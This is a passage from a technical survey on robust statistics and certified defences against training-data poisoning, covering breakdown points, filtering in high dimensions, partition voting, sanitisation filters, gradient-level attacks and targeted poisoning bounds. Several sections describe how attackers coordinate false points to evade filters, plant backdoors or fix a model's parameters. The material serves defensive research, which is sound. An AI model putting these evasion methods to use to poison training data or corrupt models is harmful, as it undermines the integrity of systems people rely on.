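| Corruption rate | Worst error of the median, Huber contamination | Worst error of the median, strong contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01σ | 0.03σ |
| 10% | 0.14σ | 0.25σ |
| 25% | 0.43σ | 0.67σ |
| 40% | 0.97σ | 1.28σ |
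| 49% | 2.06σ | 2.33σ |

At 40% Huber contamination, the median has moved to the 83rd percentile of the clean data, but it has not broken down by the formal definition.

Huber proved in 1964 that no translation-equivariant estimate has a smaller maximum bias than the median. The trimmed mean that drops a tenth of the data at each end has a larger one, 0.21σ at 10% Huber contamination, because it discards the lowest ninth of the genuine points along with the false points at the top.

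The influence function describes the other end of the curve, where there is very little corruption. It is the limit of [T((1 − η)F + ηδₓ) − T(F)]/η as η goes to zero, where F is the clean distribution and δₓ puts all its weight on the point x. For the mean it equals x minus the true mean, which can be arbitrarily large. For the median of a bell curve it is at most 1.25σ in size, however extreme x is. A quick estimate of the median's worst error is therefore 1.25εσ. At 10% corruption the estimate is 0.125σ, close to the true 0.14σ. At 25% it is 0.31σ instead of 0.43σ, and at 40% it is 0.50σ, about half the true figure. This fits a rule of thumb from Hampel, who found such extrapolations very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it.

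A high breakdown point isn't enough to identify a good estimate either. *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (Huber, 1984) showed that a family of estimates shares the median's breakdown point of 50%. In a later essay on Tukey, Huber wrote that uncritically insisting on a breakdown point near 50% is just as foolish as uncritically using a method whose breakdown point is below 5%.

The breakdown point is often less useful than the amount of corruption needed to push an estimate past a limit that matters in practice. For the median, this can be found by counting. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) prove in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* that if L of an odd number T of values are at or below a limit, the median stays at or below it after any L − ⌈T/2⌉ replacements, where ⌈T/2⌉ is half of T rounded up. If 80 of 101 values are below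 the limit, an attacker can replace any 29 of them without pushing the median above it, although the breakdown point would suggest 50. The count doesn't require the data to follow a bell curve or meet any other assumption, and they apply it to votes among models.

### Why many dimensions are harder

A single data point in machine learning may be a list of 10,000 numbers, such as the pixel values of a small image. The obvious way to extend the median to such data is to take it separately for each coordinate. This coordinate-wise median still has a breakdown point of one half, but an attacker can shift all 10,000 medians at once by adding false points with very large values in every coordinate. At 10% Huber contamination, each median moves by 0.14σ, for a total distance of 0.14σ × √10,000, or 14σ. The ordinary mean of a million clean points would be off by only about 0.1σ.

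In general this error grows like ε√d, where d is the number of dimensions. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, also has a breakdown point of one half, and Diakonikolas and Kane note that its error can be of the same order.

Tukey proposed a different median with a lower breakdown point and a much smaller error. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data on one side of any flat cut through it, and Tukey's median is the deepest point. Any cut through the true centre has half of the clean data on each side, so the centre has a depth of at least (1 − ε)/2. Now take a point at distance b from the centre and cut at right angles to the line between them. Beyond the cut there is a share (1 − ε)(1 − Φ(b/σ)) of clean data and at most a share ε of false data. The deepest point can't be shallower than the centre, so

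Φ(b/σ) ≤ (1 + ε)/(2(1 − ε)).

At 10% corruption, b is at most 0.28σ, whether there are two dimensions or 10,000. The bound becomes infinite at ε = 1/3, which is the breakdown point that Adrover and Ruiz give for Tukey's median. The other median has a higher breakdown point but fifty times the error.

*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) draws the same contrast in terms of optimal rates. The coordinatewise median achieves the best possible rate on clean data but not under contamination, while Tukey's median achieves it in both cases. Nobody knows how to compute Tukey's median efficiently in many dimensions, and Diakonikolas and Kane note that the general problem is NP-hard.

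### How filtering works

The first efficient methods that avoid most of this loss came in 2016, from Diakonikolas and five co-authors and from Lai, Rao and Vempala. The most practical one, filtering, removes suspicious points and then takes an ordinary mean of the rest.

An attacker can shift the mean even if points far from the centre are removed. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical clean point is about 100σ from the centre, because small deviations in all the coordinates add up. The attacker can place false points at that distance, where they are no farther out than typical clean points. If 100,000 of a million points are false and lie 100σ from the centre in the same direction, they shift the mean by 10σ.

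If the attacker instead scattered those 100,000 points in random directions, their effects would mostly cancel, and the mean would shift by about 0.03σ. So the method only has to find groups of false points that shift the mean in the same direction, not every false point. Such a group also increases the variance in that direction. To shift the mean by δ, a share ε of false points must lie on average δ/ε away in that direction, which adds about δ²/ε to the variance. At 10% corruption, a shift of 1σ adds about 10σ².

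The algorithm uses this as follows:

1. Compute the mean of the data and find the direction in which the data vary most. Mathematically, this is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
2. If the variance in that direction is no more than slightly above what clean data would show, return the mean and stop.
3. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
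4. Draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, and remove every point whose score reaches it.
5. Go back to the first step with the points that remain.

In the example, the variance along the attacker's direction is about 900σ², while no direction in a clean sample of this size would have a variance much above 1.2σ². The false points are 90σ from the shifted mean and score 8,100σ². The clean points are around 10σ from that mean on the other side, and hardly any score above 225σ². A random threshold between 0 and 8,100σ² therefore has about a 97% chance of removing all the false points and no clean ones. The mean of the remaining 900,000 points is off by about 0.1σ, instead of 10σ.

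A smarter attacker would place the false points closer in, where they overlap with clean ones, so the filter removes some of both. Diakonikolas and Kane show how to choose the scores so that each round removes, on average, at least as many false points as clean ones. In the version they analyse, each round can remove points only from the highest-scoring fraction ε, and it always removes the top one, so the process must end. The attacker can then only shift the mean by an amount too small to raise the variance noticeably. At 10% corruption, shifting the mean by 0.1σ adds only about 0.1σ² to the variance.

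For data with tails no heavier than a bell curve's and a known variance σ² in every direction, the error at corruption rate ε is on the order of σε√ln(1/ε) and does not depend on the number of dimensions, d. Ignoring the constant factor, that is 0.02σ at 1% corruption and 0.15σ at 10%. The method needs on the order of d/ε² points, or about a million for 10,000 dimensions and 10% corruption. The guarantee holds against strong contamination, but the proof covers only corruption rates below some small constant that Diakonikolas and Kane do not work out, so the guarantee may not apply at 10%, let alone near 50%.

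### What the clean data must look like

The proof for filtering assumes a condition that Diakonikolas and Kane call stability. When σ is 1, removing any share ε of the clean points must leave a set that, in every direction, has a mean within δ of the true mean and a variance around the true mean within δ²/ε of 1. Bell-curve data meet this condition with a small δ if there are enough points. The user can't check it because they don't know which points are clean.

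Heavy tails make δ larger. Suppose 1% of an insurer's claims are for £100,000 and the rest are for nothing, so the mean claim is £1,000 and the standard deviation σ is about £10,000. An attacker who can alter 1% of the records can change all the large claims to zero. The sample then looks exactly like that of an insurer whose claims are all for nothing, and no method can recover the £1,000 mean. The error is 0.1σ, or σ√ε. If we know only that the variance is at most σ², no method can guarantee a smaller error, up to a constant factor, and filtering achieves this bound. At 1% corruption, the bound is about five times the figure for bell-curve data. The median would not help, because it is zero even without an attack. It estimates the mean only when the clean data are roughly symmetric.

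*Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) shows that heavy tails need not add much to the error. If the variance is σ² in every direction, a form of filtering has error of order σ(√(d/n) + √ε + √(ln(1/τ)/n)), where τ is the probability that the bound fails. With n = 1,000,000 points, d = 10,000 dimensions, ε = 1% corruption and τ = one in a million, the three terms in parentheses are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.004.

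Clean data from several sources cause a different problem. Suppose 55% of the measurements come from one laboratory and 45% from another, whose instrument reads 100σ higher. An attacker who moves 6% of all the points from the lower group to the upper one gives the upper group a majority, and the median jumps by nearly 100σ. The breakdown point is still one half, because 100σ is a finite distance. The number of points the attacker must move to cause this jump depends on the size of the lower group's majority.

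Filtering works poorly on data from mixed sources, even without an attacker. If 60% of the data come from one hospital and 40% from another, with centres 10σ apart, the variance along the line between them is 25σ². A filter set for a variance of σ² will start to delete genuine patient records, mostly from the smaller hospital, because they lie further from the overall mean. The user can raise the expected variance to 25σ², but then the error guarantee becomes about 5σ√ε, ignoring constant factors, which is 1.6σ at 10% corruption.

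Some guarantees also make assumptions about the false data. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination*, study false points that carry the same random noise as clean ones and differ only in their centre. For many kinds of noise, including the bell curve, the known shape of the noise makes it possible to infer the centres, so the error can go to zero as the data grow, unlike under Huber contamination. The assumption reasonably describes badly calibrated instruments. But an attacker who can write any value into the file has no reason to add the right noise, so the guarantee does not cover them.

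### When nobody knows the corruption rate

All these bounds depend on ε, which nobody knows in practice. A trimmed mean is especially sensitive to a wrong guess. Suppose the user drops the 1,000 highest and 1,000 lowest of 10,000 values, but 1,100 of the values are false and each equals one million. Then 100 false values remain among the 8,000 kept, and the estimate is off by about 12,500.

The median avoids this problem because it has no trimming rate to set. In many dimensions, too, efficient methods can reach an error of the order √(d/n) + ε (with σ set to 1) under Huber contamination without knowing ε. What the user can't get so cheaply is an honest error bar. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, ask how small a region can be if it must contain the true mean with, say, 95% probability, when all that the user knows is that ε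 is at most 5%. The best possible width is of the order

1/√ln(n/d) + 1/√ln(1/ε).

In one dimension, the case Luo and Gao had already solved, a million clean points give an estimate with an error of about 0.001σ, but the error bar is about 0.27σ wide, ignoring constants. Halving that width would take 10²⁴ points, the fourth power of a million.

A sample that looks clean may not be. It could come from a bell curve with a slightly different centre, together with false points that the attacker chose to hide the difference. A valid confidence region has to include that other centre as well. If the corruption rate ε were known, the region's width would shrink to the order of √(d/n) + ε. So a narrow error bar for possibly corrupted data usually depends on an assumed corruption rate, which the data can't confirm.

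Computation is also an obstacle. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues show that, for a broad class of algorithms, the number of points or steps needed to reach a width of 1/√m grows like d to a power proportional to m. They give an algorithm that roughly matches this limit.

### How far an attacker can move the answer

The bounds so far compare the corrupted estimate with the truth. One can also compare the corrupted estimate with the one the same data would have given without the attack. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (Iverson, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) calls the largest such difference the empirical sensitivity.

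The error a guarantee allows can be much larger than the change an attacker causes. With 10,000 points, the median of a clean sample is typically about 0.01σ from the truth. If an attacker changes one point, the median moves only to a neighbouring value, about 0.00025σ away. The usual guarantee allows a total error of about 0.01σ after the attack, which could be mistaken for the effect of the changed point.

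Iverson and colleagues prove a lower limit for bell-curve data. With σ set to 1, any estimate whose error on clean data is of the best possible order, √(d/n), must have an empirical sensitivity of at least the order of

ε + √(εd/n).

For a million points in 10,000 dimensions and 0.1% corruption, the ε term is 0.001 and the other term is about 0.003. The ε term comes from an attacker who replaces genuine points with draws from a slightly shifted bell curve. The result looks like an ordinary sample from the shifted curve, so an accurate estimate has to shift with it. The larger term appears even if somebody replaces a random 0.1% of the points with fresh clean ones, because an estimate that makes full use of its data changes when the data change. Estimates from two such versions of a dataset should therefore differ by at least this order of magnitude, whether or not there was an attack.

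There is an estimate that matches the limit up to logarithmic factors, but computing it is not efficient.

### Small changes to every point

A breakdown point assumes that part of the data is untouched. An attacker with write access to a database might instead alter every record by an amount too small to notice. The corruption rate is then 100%, so no guarantee stated as a share of the data applies, and the corruption budget has to be a distance that limits how far the attacker can change the records.

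*On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators* (Lai and Bayraktar, 2018) analyses an attacker who sees all N points and may change each xₙ by Δxₙ, provided that the average of |Δxₙ|ᵖ is at most ηᵖ. When p = 2, η is the limit on the root-mean-square change. The paper defines the adversarial influence function as the largest possible change in the estimate divided by η, as η approaches zero.

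The ranking of the estimates reverses. The mean has a value of 1, the lowest possible among the standard estimates of a centre that Lai and Bayraktar consider. A trimmed mean that drops a share α of the points at each end has a value of about (1/(1 − 2α))^(1/p), which is 1.12 for α = 10% and p = 2. The median of 10,001 points has a value of about 100, because the attacker can use the entire budget on the middle point.

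That last figure applies only until the middle point reaches its neighbour, so it exaggerates the danger. To raise the median of a bell curve by a larger amount b, the attacker has to lift all the points between the old median and the new one up to the new one. Near the centre the density is about 0.4/σ, so the mean squared change is about 0.4b³/(3σ). If the budget η is 0.01σ, this gives b = 0.09σ. The same budget moves the mean by 0.01σ, so the median is about nine times as sensitive.

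If the attacker's budget limits each point's movement to η, the attacker can't concentrate the changes in a few points, and neither the mean nor the median can move by more than η. The median's weakness appears only when the budget limits the average movement instead.

Lai and Bayraktar also look for estimates that resist both kinds of attack. They minimise the adversarial influence function while capping the ordinary influence of any single outlier. For a bell curve, the resulting estimate responds to points near the centre and limits the influence of points in the tails, much as classical robust estimates do. It must give up some protection against small changes to every point to gain protection against large changes to a few.

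Filtering offers no extra protection against small changes to every point. If an attacker shifts all the data by the same small amount, the variance stays the same in every direction, so the filter has nothing to remove and the mean moves by the full shift.

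## Turning a breakdown point into a bound on data poisoning

A breakdown point describes an estimate, such as a mean or a median, that combines many separate data points. Training a model is different because a single false example can affect every parameter. However, a developer can train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their answers with a vote or a median. Each false example then corrupts at most one answer, so the median's breakdown point of one half applies to the fraction of models that are corrupted.

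### Voting among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, used this idea to protect classifiers:

1. Compute a hash of each training item, which is a number that depends only on the item itself, and use it to assign the item to one of k parts.
2. Train one model on each part, with a fixed random seed and the items in a fixed order.
3. Give each new input to all k models and return the most common answer.

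Inserting or deleting one item changes one part, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose there are 250 models, and for some image 150 of them answer "cat", 60 answer "dog" and the other 40 are spread over other classes. The attacker's best strategy is to turn "cat" votes into "dog" votes, each of which reduces the lead of 90 by two. After 45 such changes the vote is tied at 105 each. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class that comes first in a fixed list. The answer is therefore safe from any 45 insertions or deletions if "cat" comes first, and from any 44 if "dog" does. In general the number is

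⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋,

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

This is a certificate, a proof that a particular prediction cannot change under any corruption within a stated budget. The largest budget it covers, here 45 or 44, is the certified radius. Altering an existing item counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the altered item may end up in a different part. A radius of 45 therefore covers only 22 altered items.

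If there are only two classes, written as 0 and 1, the majority vote is the median of the models' answers. A unanimous vote of 250 models can withstand about 125 insertions, half the number of models. In a training set of 50,000 items, that is only 0.25% of the data. The percentage is small because each model is trained on its own part of about 200 items, and the proof assumes that one false item in that part is enough to change the model's answer.

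Assigning items by hash keeps an insertion from moving other items into different parts. If the developer assigned items by their position in a list instead, one insertion at the top would move every later item into a different part and could change all 250 models.

The certificate holds for any distribution of clean data and any type of model, even if the attacker knows the hash and the seeds. A developer can also compute the radius from data that may already be poisoned. If the attacker made no more changes than the radius, training on the clean data would have produced the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because models trained on clean data also make mistakes.

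*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that these votes also protect against backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data. A trigger that does fool them is an adversarial example, so the attacker doesn't need to poison the training data.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and German traffic signs. The median radius below is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

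| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

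More models allow a larger lead, but each model has less data to learn from. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 cuts each model's share from 1,000 images to 200, and the median radius falls. Even the best CIFAR-10 figure, 9 images in 50,000, is very small, and the developer gives up a lot of accuracy to get it.

The radius is much larger if the attacker can change labels but not images. Each model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version reaches 89.0% accuracy and a median radius of 392 flipped labels, or 0.8% of the data. But it gives no protection against an attacker who can upload new images.

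*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by using each item to train several models. A false item then reaches more models, but some of them may already predict the runner-up, so the attacker gains less from reaching them. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the improvement as slight.

### Predicting a number with the median

Hammoudeh and Lowd adapted the vote to regression, where the models predict a number. Their method returns the median prediction and counts how many models would have to change before the median leaves an acceptable range.

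Suppose 251 models, each trained on its own part of the data, estimate the price of a house, and 201 of the estimates are £320,000 or less. The median stays at or below £320,000 as long as a majority of the estimates, at least 126, do too, so an attacker can corrupt any 75 models without pushing it higher. If 176 estimates are £280,000 or more, the attacker can corrupt any 50 models without pushing the median below £280,000. The certified radius for the range £280,000 to £320,000 is the smaller of these two numbers, 50.

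The number of changes the median can withstand is different if the attacker adds or removes predictions instead of replacing them. When L of T values are at or below the limit, the median stays at or below it after any 2L − T − 1 insertions and deletions. For example, if the values are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and the limit is 5.4, then L is 4 and T is 5, so the median can withstand any two deletions. Deleting 2 and 3 leaves a median of 5, but deleting 4 as well raises it to 5.5. The same median can withstand only one replacement. This version is useful for nearest-neighbour methods, which predict from the most similar training items, so that each item is a vote.

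Bounds for partition votes assume that one change to a model's data can change its answer to anything, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call the unit-cost assumption. This is often too pessimistic. Suppose five models predict 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and an attacker needs at least 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 changes, respectively, to corrupt them. To push the median above 5.4, the attacker must corrupt two of the four models that predicted less than 5.4, which takes at least 3 + 4 = 7 changes. The radius is therefore 6, while the unit-cost assumption gives 1.

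With these refinements, Hammoudeh and Lowd could guarantee the accuracy of up to half of the test predictions at 1% corruption and up to 30% at 4%. Some of their experiments let the attacker delete items but not insert any, which is a weaker threat model than their theorems use.

### Filtering out suspicious training data

Training hundreds of models takes a lot of computation, and a more common defence is to delete training items that look unusual and train one model on the rest. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out how much damage an attacker can still do to a two-class linear classifier protected this way. The attacker knows the clean data and the filter, and adds false points whose number is a fraction ε of the number of clean points.

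The loss is a penalty for how badly a model does on an example. Steinhardt and colleagues use the hinge loss, which is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so the average loss is never smaller than the error rate. Write ℓ(θ; x, y) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on the example (x, y), and F for the set of points that pass the filter. The model's average loss on new data is then at most about

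min over θ of [average loss on clean data + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y) over F].

Training picks the parameters with the lowest total loss, so that loss can't be higher than the total loss for any other θ. Each false point adds at most as much loss as the worst point that passes the filter. Suppose some θ has an average clean loss of 0.05 and the worst point that passes has a loss of 2. With 3% poison, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11, so at most about 11% of answers are wrong. If a point with a loss of 10 can pass, the bound rises to 0.35.

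The bound assumes that there is enough data for the model's performance on its training data to carry over to new data, and that the filter does not delete clean points the model needs. The bound limits only the average error, so it gives no guarantee about any single prediction.

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true centre of each class. They tested it on two image datasets, MNIST ones and sevens, and dogs and fish. Their attacks never raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. The bounds were 7% and 10%. On IMDB film reviews, which have many more irrelevant features for an attacker to exploit, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%.

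A real filter has to estimate the centres from data that may be poisoned. The filter in these experiments estimated them with ordinary means, which have a breakdown point of almost zero. With up to 5% poison, the bounds for the two image datasets were still useful. With 30%, the attack moved the centres and raised the error on ones and sevens to 40%.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), the same researchers designed attacks against the particular defence in place. They tested five kinds of filter on linear classifiers. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error on Enron's spam data from 3% to 24%, and on the IMDB reviews from 12% to 29%. Older attacks had failed against the same filters, mostly because their designers had not considered any defence. A developer who tested only with those attacks would have thought that the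 filters worked.

The attacks succeed by coordinating the false points. One of the filters deletes points that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour, so an attacker can place six or more false points in the same spot to make them one another's neighbours. Another filter deletes points with a high loss. To evade it, the attacker picks a bad model that fits the training data fairly well, then adds points that have a low loss under that model and pull training towards it. Koh and colleagues prove that, for common two-class linear classifiers, two distinct points repeated many times can be as effective as a varied set.

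Koh and colleagues conclude that such filters are well suited to anomalies that arise independently, such as natural noise, but not to points that an attacker places together. The filtering method from robust statistics estimates a mean better because it searches for this kind of coordination.

Newer filters have not solved the problem. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026), the attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and gives up some damage to make the false points look more normal. These attacks evaded the leading defences for regression, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an unprotected one. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a new filter that handles such attacks better, but testing it against them does not prove a bound.

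### Bounding one training run

Another approach is to follow a single training run and calculate all the parameter values that poisoned data could have led to. Most models learn by gradient descent. For each example, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest. Each training step averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction.

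In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) compute a region that contains every set of parameters an attacker could make training reach. Suppose a model has one parameter, each gradient is limited to between −1 and 1, and the attacker replaces one example in a batch of 100. This changes the average gradient by at most 0.02. If each step is 0.1 times the average gradient, the attack shifts the parameter by at most 0.002 in the first step. In the next step the clean gradients are uncertain too, because they depend on the parameter, so the interval of possible parameter values can grow by more than another 0.002. If every model in the final region gives the same answer to an input, that answer is certified.

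The method can handle attackers who alter many items slightly or a few items arbitrarily, and it works for neural networks without an ensemble. Its certificates are always valid, but the region may be much larger than what an attacker could reach, and after many steps it may be too large to certify anything. The proof also assumes a particular random seed and data order, so a developer who retrains with another seed needs a new certificate.

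*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes the looseness by writing the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimization problem. Solving it gives the worst possible attack and therefore an exact certificate, again for one seed and data order.

The exact method has so far worked only on very small problems. The experiments used models with a single linear layer and training sets of 80 to 320 points. With 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. With more flips, its bound was still valid but not exact. Methods that bound the region step by step certified none of the test predictions in these experiments, which the 2026 paper attributes to the small datasets.

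Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, study the smallest number of labels an attacker must flip before some linear classifier fits the altered training labels and gives the attacker's chosen answer on one input. They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no exact algorithm is likely to be fast on every problem. In one example, flipping two labels out of thousands was enough to get a handwritten 0 classified as a 4.

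Dividing the data helps here too, because each small part is much easier to solve. A classifier that fits the whole altered training set also fits each part of it, so adding up the flips needed in each part gives a lower bound on the flips needed for the whole set.

### Subsampling and noise

In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train multiple models, each on a random sample of the data with random noise added, and return the models' most common answer. Randomized smoothing protects a model's inputs in a similar way, and their method extends it to the training data.

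Suppose an attacker alters 60 of 60,000 images, and each model in a voting ensemble trains on 100 images drawn at random. The chance that a model's sample contains no altered image is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%, so the attack can change at most 9.5% of the votes on average. If the winner leads by more than 19 percentage points, the attack cannot change the answer.

The noise helps if the attacker can alter each image only slightly. If they can move each image by a distance of at most 0.5, and the noise in every pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ = 0.5, the original and altered images look very similar once the noise is added. If a sample contains s altered images, the chance that they affect the model's answer is at most 2Φ(r/2) − 1, where r = 0.5√s/σ and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For one altered image, this is 38%. Averaging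 over the possible values of s gives 3.7% instead of 9.5%, so a lead of 7.4 points is enough.

If the attacker can move each image by a distance of 2, the figure is 9.1%, and the noise provides almost no benefit. In Rose and Oprea's experiments on MNIST, adding noise to subsampling likewise made the certified radius substantially larger when the distance limit was 1, but left it almost the same when the limit was 2. The noise would not help against an attacker who can replace images entirely, because that attacker has no distance limit.

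The framework also covers flipped labels and backdoors, including a trigger of limited size in the test image. For a backdoor attack on a model that tells ones from sevens, Rose and Oprea certified more than 45% of test images as correct with 2% of the training set altered. An earlier method, which added noise to the whole training set without subsampling, could certify nothing useful beyond 0.5%. They trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Unlike a partition vote, each certificate has a chance of being wrong, which they set at 0.1%, because the vote is estimated from a finite number of models.

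### When a robust average does not protect the model

Another idea, which takes less compute, is to train one model but replace the average gradient in each step with a robust estimate. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) proves that limiting how far an attacker can move the gradient doesn't always limit how far they can move the model.

One false point is enough to control a linear regression that has no defence. For parameters α, the gradient of the example (x, y) is (αᵀx − y)x. Training stops where the gradients add up to zero, so an attacker can make it stop at a chosen α by adding one point whose gradient g cancels all the others. The point with x = g and y = αᵀg − 1 has this gradient.

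Hoang considers two defences. One is the geometric median. The other is the clipped mean, which shortens every gradient above a set length before averaging. If there are more honest points than poisoned ones, neither can be pushed arbitrarily far. But let H be the number of honest points, P the number of poisoned points and D the number of parameters. Once

D ≥ 169(H/P)²,

an attacker can pick any model at all and choose P points that make training stay there if it arrives. With 100 honest points for every poisoned one, this happens at 1.69 million parameters.

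In D dimensions, a random direction has a component of only about 1/√D along any given direction. Honest gradients therefore point in nearly perpendicular directions and most of their effect cancels, but an attacker can choose points whose effects do not cancel.

The geometric median makes this easy to calculate because each gradient pulls on it with the same force, say one unit, whatever its length. The attacker gives ordinary-looking inputs the labels that the chosen model α would produce. These points have a gradient of zero at α, and P of them can hold the geometric median at zero against a pull of up to P units. Hoang proves that the expected pull of an honest gradient is at most 12/√D. With 1.69 million parameters, √D is 1,300, so 100 honest points pull with an expected force of at most 1,200/1,300, about 0.92. The single poisoned point can resist a force of 1. The number 169 is 13²,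 which leaves some room above 12² for chance fluctuations.

This is consistent with the geometric median's breakdown point of one half, which guarantees only that the error stays finite while fewer than half the inputs are corrupted. In many dimensions, a finite error can still cancel the true gradient completely.

The theorem has strong assumptions. It covers linear and logistic regression, and the honest inputs must be isotropic, meaning distributed the same way in every direction, whereas most real data vary much more in some directions than in others. The theorem also requires H to be at least 6,272·D·ln D, which for 1.69 million parameters is about 150 billion honest points. Hoang gives a version for smaller datasets, but it needs at least 728√(H ln D) poisoned points. For 100 million honest points and the same number of parameters, that is about 28 million, so the ratio is far from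 100 to 1. The theorem proves that training stays at the attacker's model once it gets there, but doesn't prove that it gets there from its usual starting point.

Hoang suspects that the problem affects any reasonable way of combining gradients. That seems too pessimistic as a general claim about robust means, because filtering largely keeps the error from growing with dimension. Hoang's theorem does not settle whether filtering gradients would make training safe.

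In experiments on artificial data and on linear classifiers for MNIST, Hoang found that using fewer dimensions could make a model more accurate under attack. A smaller model can express less, but it also gives the attacker fewer directions to exploit. The attack depends on control over the inputs. Hoang estimates that an attacker who can only flip labels does about √D times less harm, so a defence that passes a label-flipping test may still fail badly against false inputs.

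### Poisoning aimed at one input

In targeted poisoning, the attacker knows which input matters and can use the whole budget on it. How much this helps depends on how many separate facts the learner has to pick up from the data. Learning theorists measure this with the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of rules can label in every possible way. A threshold on a line ("everything above this number is spam") has a VC dimension of 1, and a straight line in a plane has a VC dimension of 3.

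*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who sees the training data and the target, then replaces a share ε of the data. If some rule in the class is always right, the best achievable error is proportional to dε, where d is the class's VC dimension.

Suppose the mail includes 50 form letters, each 0.1% of the mail, and knowing whether one is spam reveals nothing about the others. The attacker can change ten of the 10,000 training emails, which is about the number of copies of each letter. An untargeted attacker can hide whether one letter is spam, which affects 0.1% of the mail, but a targeted attacker can hide this for whichever letter is about to arrive, so the learner has to guess on 5% of the mail. That 5% is dε, with d = 50 and ε = 0.1%.

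A partition vote shows why an error proportional to dε is achievable. Suppose 100 of a million items are poisoned, so ε is 0.01%, and d is again 50. If the data is split into 1,000 parts of 1,000 items, with one model trained on each, at most a tenth of the models are poisoned. A good learner with m clean items has an error of about d/m, which here is 5%. For the vote to be wrong, at least 40% of the models must be unpoisoned and still wrong. Since only 5% are wrong on average, this can happen on at most one input in eight. That bound is 25dε, which is proportional to dε, although the multiple is large.

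Hanneke and colleagues achieve the optimal rate with a deterministic learner. The learner can also certify its answers against about εN replacements in a dataset of N items, for all but a share of inputs proportional to dε. These results ignore computing time, so they don't guarantee a practical algorithm.

The problem is harder when even the best rule makes mistakes. Suppose a learner trains on 10,000 coin tosses and has to predict the next one. A deterministic learner might answer "heads" if it counts at least 5,000 heads and "tails" otherwise. If the coin is fair, the count falls within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time. In those cases, an attacker who knows the next toss and can change 100 of the training tosses can force the wrong answer. The learner is then wrong more than 95% of the time overall, compared with half the time for random guessing. Hanneke and colleagues prove that every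 deterministic learner has a weakness of this kind, which can double the error of the best rule.

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues show in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) that randomness solves this problem. The learner can make its chance of answering "heads" rise steadily, from 0 when 40% of the tosses are heads to 1 when 60% are. Changing 1% of the tosses then changes that chance by at most 5 percentage points. Even without an attack, the learner will sometimes give the less likely answer, but for a coin this adds at most 2.5 percentage points of error.

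The best width for the rise balances these two effects and is of order √ε. With d separate coins, the attacker can use the whole budget on the one that matters, so ε becomes dε. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable excess error (error beyond that of the best rule) is of order √(dε), up to logarithmic factors. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01%, dε is 1% and √(dε) is 10%, so the lack of a perfect rule makes targeted poisoning much more damaging.

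Chornomaz and colleagues prove that a suitable learner does equally well even if the attacker sees its random choices before poisoning the data. The true distribution does not depend on those choices, so the attacker can't set the coin's bias exactly at the threshold the choices produce.

### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a simpler limit on how much poison any defence can tolerate. They conjecture that if the best learner needs n clean examples to answer a particular input accurately, no defence trained on N examples can withstand more than a constant times N/n insertions and deletions. If n is 1,000 and N is a million, the limit is of the order of 1,000 insertions and deletions.

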